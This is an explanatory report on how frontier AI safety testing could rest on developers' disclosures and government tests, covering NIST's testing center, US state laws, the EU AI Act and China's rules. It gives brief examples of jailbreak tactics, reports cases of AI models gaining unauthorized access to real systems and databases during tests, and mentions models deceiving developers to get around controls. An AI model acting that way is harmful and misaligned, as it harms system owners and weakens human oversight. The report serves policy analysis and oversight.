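# Can AI safety testing be built on developers' disclosures and government tests?

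## What is being proposed, and who would run the tests?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that train them, known as developers, test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. One proposal would require developers to share their safety test results with the government and have public bodies write and run their own tests before a model is released. In the United States, the obvious candidate to run these tests is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute, which already has an AI testing center, CAISI. Some testing of this kind already happens under agreements between companies and governments. It is unclear whether the proposed system would catch a dangerous model, and whether anyone would then stop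 it.

### The release gate

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield set out the same two parts, under the name "release gate regulation", in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, put online in July 2025). Developers would share the results of their own safety tests. Over time, outside testers, chiefly the government AI safety institutes, would run tests too. They would need structured access to the model, meaning a controlled way to query and probe it, and perhaps also the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

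Belfield goes further than the plain proposal, suggesting that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released at all. If the tests did not show that the model and its protections were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, more protections or further training. A government without that power could still collect results and run tests for years, and learn a good deal from them, but it could not block a release.

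Belfield specifies no tests and leaves the technical detail to the safety institutes, NIST, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which were all still working on it in 2024. The plan's strength therefore depends heavily on what they have produced since.

The gate is one of four duties in the scheme. Developers would also notify the government before a very large training run, report how they protect the model against theft, and report large data centres. Extra scrutiny starts when training uses 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Belfield grants that computing power is only a proxy. Going by what a model can do would be more direct, but often nobody learns that until training has finished or the public already has the model. Tests at the gate would measure what the model can do, but they come late, so Belfield suggests running some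 of them during training.

Belfield thinks the scheme is manageable because only five to ten companies in the world can afford frontier training, and each does one or two such runs a year. Governments could also withhold access to scarce advanced chips from a company that refuses to take part. Belfield acknowledges that all of this assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power. If better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could produce equally capable models, governments would have more developers to watch and less leverage over each.

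### What a safety test can measure

"Safety test" can refer to at least three quite different measurements, so a duty to share safety test results is only as good as its definition of the term.

A capability test measures the best a model can do at a task. For example, a tester might put the model on a mock-up of a small firm's office network and see whether it can get from the receptionist's login to the payroll files. Because a careless prompt can make a capable model look harmless, testers have to work on the prompts, the tools and sometimes further training to get its best performance. This work is called elicitation.

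A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. For example, a tester asks how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, gets a refusal, and then tries again by posing as a novelist or a worried parent, or by asking in Welsh.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do unprompted. For example, a tester might give a model a month of receipts to add up, with one page missing, and see whether it reports the gap or makes up a number.

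A regime needs all of these tests because each misses risks that another covers. Refusals that work today may fail next month if someone posts a way around them, and they may disappear altogether if someone steals the weights. Only a capability test shows how much harm could follow. But a strong model can get the same capability results with good protections or none, and the public's exposure depends on those protections. Propensity tests cover harm that nobody requests, such as an AI agent deceiving its own user, which a filter built to spot malicious customers may not prevent.

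What a test measures depends on which version of the model is tested. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are right for capability tests, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do, but testing them gives no information about the protections on the version customers will use. Similarly, a developer with a vague duty to share "safety test results" could comply by providing extensive data on refusal rates and nothing on capability.

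### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift studies

Testers have several ways of making these measurements. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on many models. For example, a benchmark might have five hundred virology questions, which software marks against an answer key. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's guidance is that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time. They work less well where the task keeps changing, where marking needs judgement, or where a person works alongside the model. The limitation on testing people and models together matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because the usual misuse scenario involves a person using the model.

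In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker. They pursue a goal, such as getting the model to write working malware, without a fixed script, so they can change tactics whenever one fails. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but an unsuccessful exercise is much harder to interpret because the result depends on who was attacking, for how long and with what access.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. In the most rigorous design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the real one. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Suppose 8 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 3 of 20 succeed without it. The uplift is 40% minus 15%, or 25 percentage points, but with groups that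 small the 95% margin of error is about 27 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Researchers can run thousands of benchmark questions overnight, but to narrow the margin in an uplift study they have to find more volunteers.

The control group matters as much as the model, because without it nobody can tell whether the volunteers needed help. NIST has observed that many AI evaluations lack such human baselines, and that some published benchmark results leave out error bars. Official guidance on uplift studies is very new. NIST released the first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, 2026, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

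### NIST and the government testers

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency. Its functions under the U.S. Code (2021) include developing methods for testing materials, structures, equipment and systems, and cooperating with industry and other governments on "voluntary consensus standards". These are technical rules that the interested parties agree on, and they are optional unless a law or contract requires them.

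NIST's work on AI has followed the same pattern. NIST notes that Congress directed it to develop a *voluntary* risk management framework for AI, and it did so with companies and other public bodies. NIST's Elham Tabassi told Nextgov, in *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023), that the aim is clear, usable guidance that becomes the basis for good policy. Any requirement to follow that guidance has to come from someone else. Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science office, urged the Senate that year to require federal agencies to use the NIST framework.

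Writing tests for frontier models therefore fits NIST's ordinary work, unlike blocking a release. One advantage is that a company may show more to an institute that cannot fine it. But the company can also show less or stop cooperating, and the institute has no power of its own to compel it.

This report uses the name CAISI throughout, though the body has had three names since 2023. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the US AI Safety Institute, to be housed within NIST, on November 1, 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Two days earlier, President Biden had signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to report safety test results to the government. NIST describes its own share of the work under the order as covering benchmarks, red-teaming guidelines and test environments.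 In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same as before. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Executive Gov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The new term covers the same technology for now, because the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating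 era of Super Intelligence’*).

The center's written tasks have barely changed since June 2025. Those listed on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate is mostly for capability tests, and it mentions covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems. It neither forbids nor clearly calls for propensity tests on American models.

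The United States already does the testing half of the proposal, within those limits and with developers' consent. Edwards reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after public release.

The British government launched its testing body, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week that the US government announced its own. The US Department of Commerce named the British institute as a partner for the American center from the start, and NIST now lists joint work by the two. Both governments also belong to an international network on AI measurement, whose ten members include the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

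### Where the regime could fail

Under the proposed regime, the developer sends the government a file of test results for its model. The information may be incomplete or inaccurate, because the developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote them up, and it has a product it wants to release.

Government testers then run their own tests, which are valid only if they measure the danger they are supposed to measure. A virology exam may be a poor measure of whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and a test that does a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities may find only a fraction of them.

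Even if a model passes, the result may not support a claim about catastrophe. Testers see a limited number of tasks over a limited time, while a catastrophe would be a rare event among a very large number of uses, some of them by people more patient than the testers.

If a model fails a test, the developer might hold it back, add protections, or release it anyway. An institute that works by voluntary agreement cannot decide which.

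Some rough arithmetic shows how the answers combine. Take a model that really is dangerous. Let *d* be the chance that the developer's file reveals the danger, *g* the chance that the government's tests do, and *a* the chance that somebody holds the model back once the danger is known. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the chance of stopping the model is

*a* × [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*)].

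If *d* and *g* are each 50%, the evidence reveals the danger 75% of the time, and one dangerous model in four gets a clean result from both. If *a* is 40%, the regime stops only 30% of dangerous models. Even perfect tests would raise that only to 40%, because the share stopped can't exceed *a*.

The numbers are made up, and the two sets of tests are probably less independent than assumed. Government testers may depend on the developer for access to the model and for advice on getting its best performance, so both sets could miss the same dangers. If they missed exactly the same ones, the second set would add nothing and the 30% would fall to 20%.

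## What must developers already tell governments about their safety tests?

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to give the government their safety test results. California has a disclosure law in force, New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union and China have their own rules. The federal government also had a disclosure requirement for about a year, and as written it came closer to the two-part proposal than any American rule since.

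### The federal reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and how each model performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write.

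That last duty joined the two halves of the proposal, because NIST would set the method and the company would run the tests itself and report the results to the government. Until NIST finished, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to hold up a release.

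Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defense. Biden could therefore act without Congress, but only to gather information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. Neither the rule nor NIST's guidance on misuse risks was final when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

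The order is no longer in effect, but its threshold of 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most state bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026.

### A plan, a summary, full results or access

Disclosure laws can ask for very different amounts of information. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices grow a virus.

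- A plan states that the developer will run such tests, and what result it would treat as dangerous.
- A summary reports that the model stayed below the danger line.
- Full results include the scores, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and transcripts of what the model wrote. A virologist reading them might notice that the testers cut the model off after ten minutes.
- Access to the model lets the government run the experiment again, for longer or with better prompts.

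An official who sees only a summary can check that a test took place but can't judge how good it was. At a minimum, the proposal requires developers to disclose their full results and give government testers access.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have duties concerning safety tests. A start-up with billions in investment but low revenue could therefore train a frontier model and publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

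It is hard to say how many models this covers. CSIS, using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because developers often keep their training figures private. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year from January 2027, and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

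A large developer must produce three kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, published on its website, which describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests against them, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights. The law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and doesn't prescribe any tests or thresholds. A company that never uses outside assessors could presumably comply by saying so. Because the company must then follow its own framework, it has a reason to promise little.

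The next document is a transparency report, which the company must publish on its website by the time it releases a model. It must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the report that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. The state gets no separate copy, so officials may first read about a model's test results on the day it is released.

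Finally, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months with these summaries as the state's only routine source of information about it.

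A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition covers both misuse and a model's own conduct, but the developer decides which tests to run for each.

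Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read that text, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a materially false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. But penalties can add up. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California, New York and Illinois do not clearly cap the total for a continuing violation.

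SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a testing agreement with CAISI might create such a conflict. The state would then know less about the models that the federal government has examined most closely.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January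 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely and drops the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It is still somewhat stricter than California's law. The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". The confidential summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and developers need that office's agreement to file them less often than quarterly. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

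New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list owners, addresses and contact people, along with "all the information required by the office". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. The quoted wording might let New York ask for more information about tests without a new law, though a developer could argue that the legislature meant only company details.

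Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI safety law. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The release-day transparency report has no later start date of its own, but it summarizes assessments made under the framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028.

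The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has fallen short, and how good its internal controls are.

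This is an audit of compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model. A company that promised a weak virology test and ran it as promised could get a clean report. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency receive the report with the company's redactions, so they don't see everything the auditor sees. Illinois's law improves slightly on the laws it was modeled on by requiring summaries of test results to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can compare them across companies without copying figures out of PDFs.

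Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard because developers release models nationwide. That standard may not last. CSIS notes that a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and bills now before Congress could also change the standard.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because its strictest duties for general-purpose AI start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, with no minimum revenue. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also apply those duties to smaller models. CSIS lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies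 a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this some other way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

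Under that chapter, a signatory must send the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first and the rest within weeks. In the report, the company must explain how it evaluated the model, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection keeps a company from showing only its model's best behavior, but five samples from a test with thousands of attempts will usually miss a rare failure. The office receives the report unredacted unless a national security law forbids it. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

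The code also calls for outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a company is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the Act.

Companies outside the code must still document their tests and results under the Act, and the AI Office can demand those documents. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model through an online connection or by examining its source code. These powers are for investigating particular models, and a company doesn't have to wait for an official test before releasing one.

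European incident reporting is broader too. The code's deadlines run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health, rights or property. Companies must also assess societal risks that the American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

### China

China does require some companies to get approval before they open a generative AI service to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The provider submits its self-assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which also puts questions to the model itself. The rule has no computing threshold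 and doesn't cover systems that a company uses only in-house.

China already has a pre-release check that combines a developer's own results with government tests, but it mostly covers the content of a model's answers. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, infringement of commercial rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31. In each sample of 1,000 or more questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

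Some dangerous requests would fall under headings such as terrorism or national security. But these safeguard tests allow 100 bad answers in 1,000, which is strange if even one of them could help someone make a pathogen. The standard doesn't measure uplift, hacking ability or whether a model would evade control. Chinese standards bodies discuss those dangers in a separate governance framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, but it is only guidance and providers don't register against it.

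### The laws side by side

| Rule | In force | Who is covered | What government receives | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Red-team results, training plans, weight protections | No publication required | None set in the order |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Models above 10^26; test disclosures only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries on internal use, usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Framework and summary of results, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
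| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California | Summaries on internal use; incidents within 72 hours; ownership details | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Models above 10^25, or designated by the AI Office | Model report with methods, results and samples; incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary, where it helps manage risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
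| China | August 2023 | Public services that could sway opinion | Self-assessment, test questions, use of the model | The service's name on a public register | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

Measured by how much each rule can compel, they line up as follows.

| Rule | Plan | Summary of results | Results with methods and transcripts | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
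| Executive Order 14110 | No | Yes | Possibly; never settled | No |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois | From 2028 | Yes | To a private auditor, where needed | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, with samples of transcripts | In an investigation |
| China | Yes | Yes | Content tests | Content tests |

American state officials have no routine right to see more than a summary. Federal testers see more only because companies choose to give them access, through the agreements with CAISI and a voluntary scheme that the White House set up in June 2026.

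### California's first year

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The report's guiding phrase was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers risk locking in bad policy if they write rules too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait too long. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence then helps lawmakers write better rules.

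SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems right, since the law provides for no inspections or audits. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

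Defenders reply that disclosure is a sensible start. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues also call the law a first step, and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. One of these writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic.

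The clearest result of California's law so far is that New York and Illinois have imitated it. There is little official information from California itself, partly because the quarterly summaries are confidential and the first public reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints aren't due until January 1, 2027. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still treated basic questions as choices for the state to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

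They also want the government to receive more information about serious incidents. They write that in the year since SB 53 passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model broke into someone else's database but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the incident would usually fall outside the definition, and the developer would not have to report it.

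## Can a regulator rely on tests run by the company it regulates?

For practical reasons, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois wrote laws that leave testing to developers, so officials learn about a model only what its developer decided to measure.

### The case for letting developers test

A developer knows its model better than any outsider does. Its engineers know what went into the training data, which prompts and tools bring out the best performance, and how earlier versions misbehaved.

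The company also has the computing power for large investigations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the company's search for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as serious. A government institute probably could not run a search this large, even if it had the transcripts.

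A developer can also test a model throughout training, while there is still time to make changes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument for placing outside evaluators inside the company, where they can observe a model's development and the decisions made about it.

Developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude to produce training feedback. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, across 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that acts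 against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

This episode also shows that an honest company can be wrong about its own safety. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal setting had switched off the logging along with the filters, so no monitoring system recorded the traffic. Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off. The company found no clearly malicious use, but acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

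Similarly, having to show transcripts to an outsider improved Anthropic's own search for the break-ins before the outsider had read anything. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch containing one of the four. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models.

### When silence counts as bad news

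Under certain conditions, sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it even if no law makes them, because withholding it looks suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed this separately in 1981. A regulator might hope, for the same reason, that it needn't worry about companies withholding test results.

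Suppose every developer knows its model's danger score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If none of them published its score, the regulator would assume 50 for each, the average. Any developer with a score below 50 would then look safer by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining scores must lie between 50 and 100, so the regulator assumes 75, and everyone below 75 publishes too. The regulator then assumes 87.5, and the process continues until only the developer of the worst possible model has nothing to gain by publishing. The regulator can therefore safely treat silence as a fail.

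The argument holds only if published scores are true, which penalties for false statements help ensure. It also requires that publishing them does no harm. But test results can contain trade secrets, or hints for someone building a weapon, so a developer may have good reasons to withhold a reassuring result.

The regulator must also know that the developer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye examined what happens otherwise in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and the regulator can't tell which ones. A silent developer may then have nothing to hide, so the regulator has to treat silence more leniently. With the same spread of scores, the process stops at about 59. Developers that tested and scored below 59 publish, those that scored above 59 keep quiet, and the regulator assumes a score of 59 for every silent developer. About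 41% of the developers with a result hide it, and a model that scored 95 gets the same treatment as one that nobody tested.

A developer that runs several tests and reports only one is even harder to catch, because the regulator already has a result and may not think to ask about the others.

### Reporting the best of ten tests

Say that the regulator's limit is a danger score of 45 and that a model's true score is 50, so the model ought to fail. Tests are noisy. Each version of this one has a standard error of 5 points, so about two thirds of results will land between 45 and 55. To pass, the model has to come out at least one standard error below its true score. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance of that on a single honest test is

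P(*Z* < (45 − 50)/5) = P(*Z* < −1) ≈ 0.159, or 16%,

where *Z* is the error measured in standard errors.

Now let the developer run ten independent versions and report only the lowest score. The regulator sees a fail only if all ten versions come out above 45, so the chance of a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.159)^10 ≈ 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, or 82%.

Even four versions would give the developer about a 50% chance of passing. With ten, the lowest score will be about 42 on average, which looks like a comfortable pass. Nobody has lied, since the test was real and the developer recorded the score correctly.

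A developer can easily produce ten versions of a test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself warns that results can shift with minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. A developer may even select favorable versions in good faith. If its researchers look for bugs only in the versions that gave alarming scores, they will mostly throw out alarming scores. Real versions would share some errors, though, so choosing among ten would help the developer less than if their errors were independent.

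One remedy is pre-registration. Before testing, the developer files a list of the test versions it will run, how it will score them and what counts as a pass, and afterwards it reports everything on the list. If it lists a single version, the chance of a wrong pass goes back to 16%. If it lists all ten and reports the average, the standard error shrinks to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. The model would then pass only if the average came out more than three standard errors too low. The chance of that is below 0.1%, compared with 82% when the regulator doesn't see all ten results.

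Medicine offers some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US institute. They found that 57% of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

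AI developers could get around registration more easily than drug companies. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on three thousand patients before registering it, but a developer can try several versions of a benchmark overnight and register the one on which its model does best. To prevent this, the regulator would need to keep some questions secret or see logs of earlier runs.

Registration also doesn't correct a test that is wrong in the same direction every time. If weak prompting takes 8 points off every version, the scores will cluster around 42 instead of 50. The model then passes 73% of the time on a single test and 97% of the time on the average of ten.

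### What developers commit to

In the example, the regulator set the limit at 45, but under the American state laws the developer sets its own limit in its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

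Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to criteria that no AI company meets.

The most important scores for a regulator are those on defining how much risk a company would accept, where every company scored below 25%. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a developer can decide what counts as "severe" after seeing its test results. Most of the frameworks also qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling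 and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria build on an earlier proposal by one of the study's authors, and they hold companies to the standard of industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. So the overall percentages are less informative than the specific gaps.

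A developer can also change its own limits. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. According to the Russian article, the biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help an attacker and now covers only those that can substitute for scarce human experts. The new wording may well be better, since "significantly" is vague, but Anthropic set and changed a threshold that it has to stay under itself.

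### What METR found behind Anthropic's reports

Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a developer's safety claims. METR has seen more than most because Anthropic has let it review several risk reports.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of the February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The section relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do such research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

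In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's chapter on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

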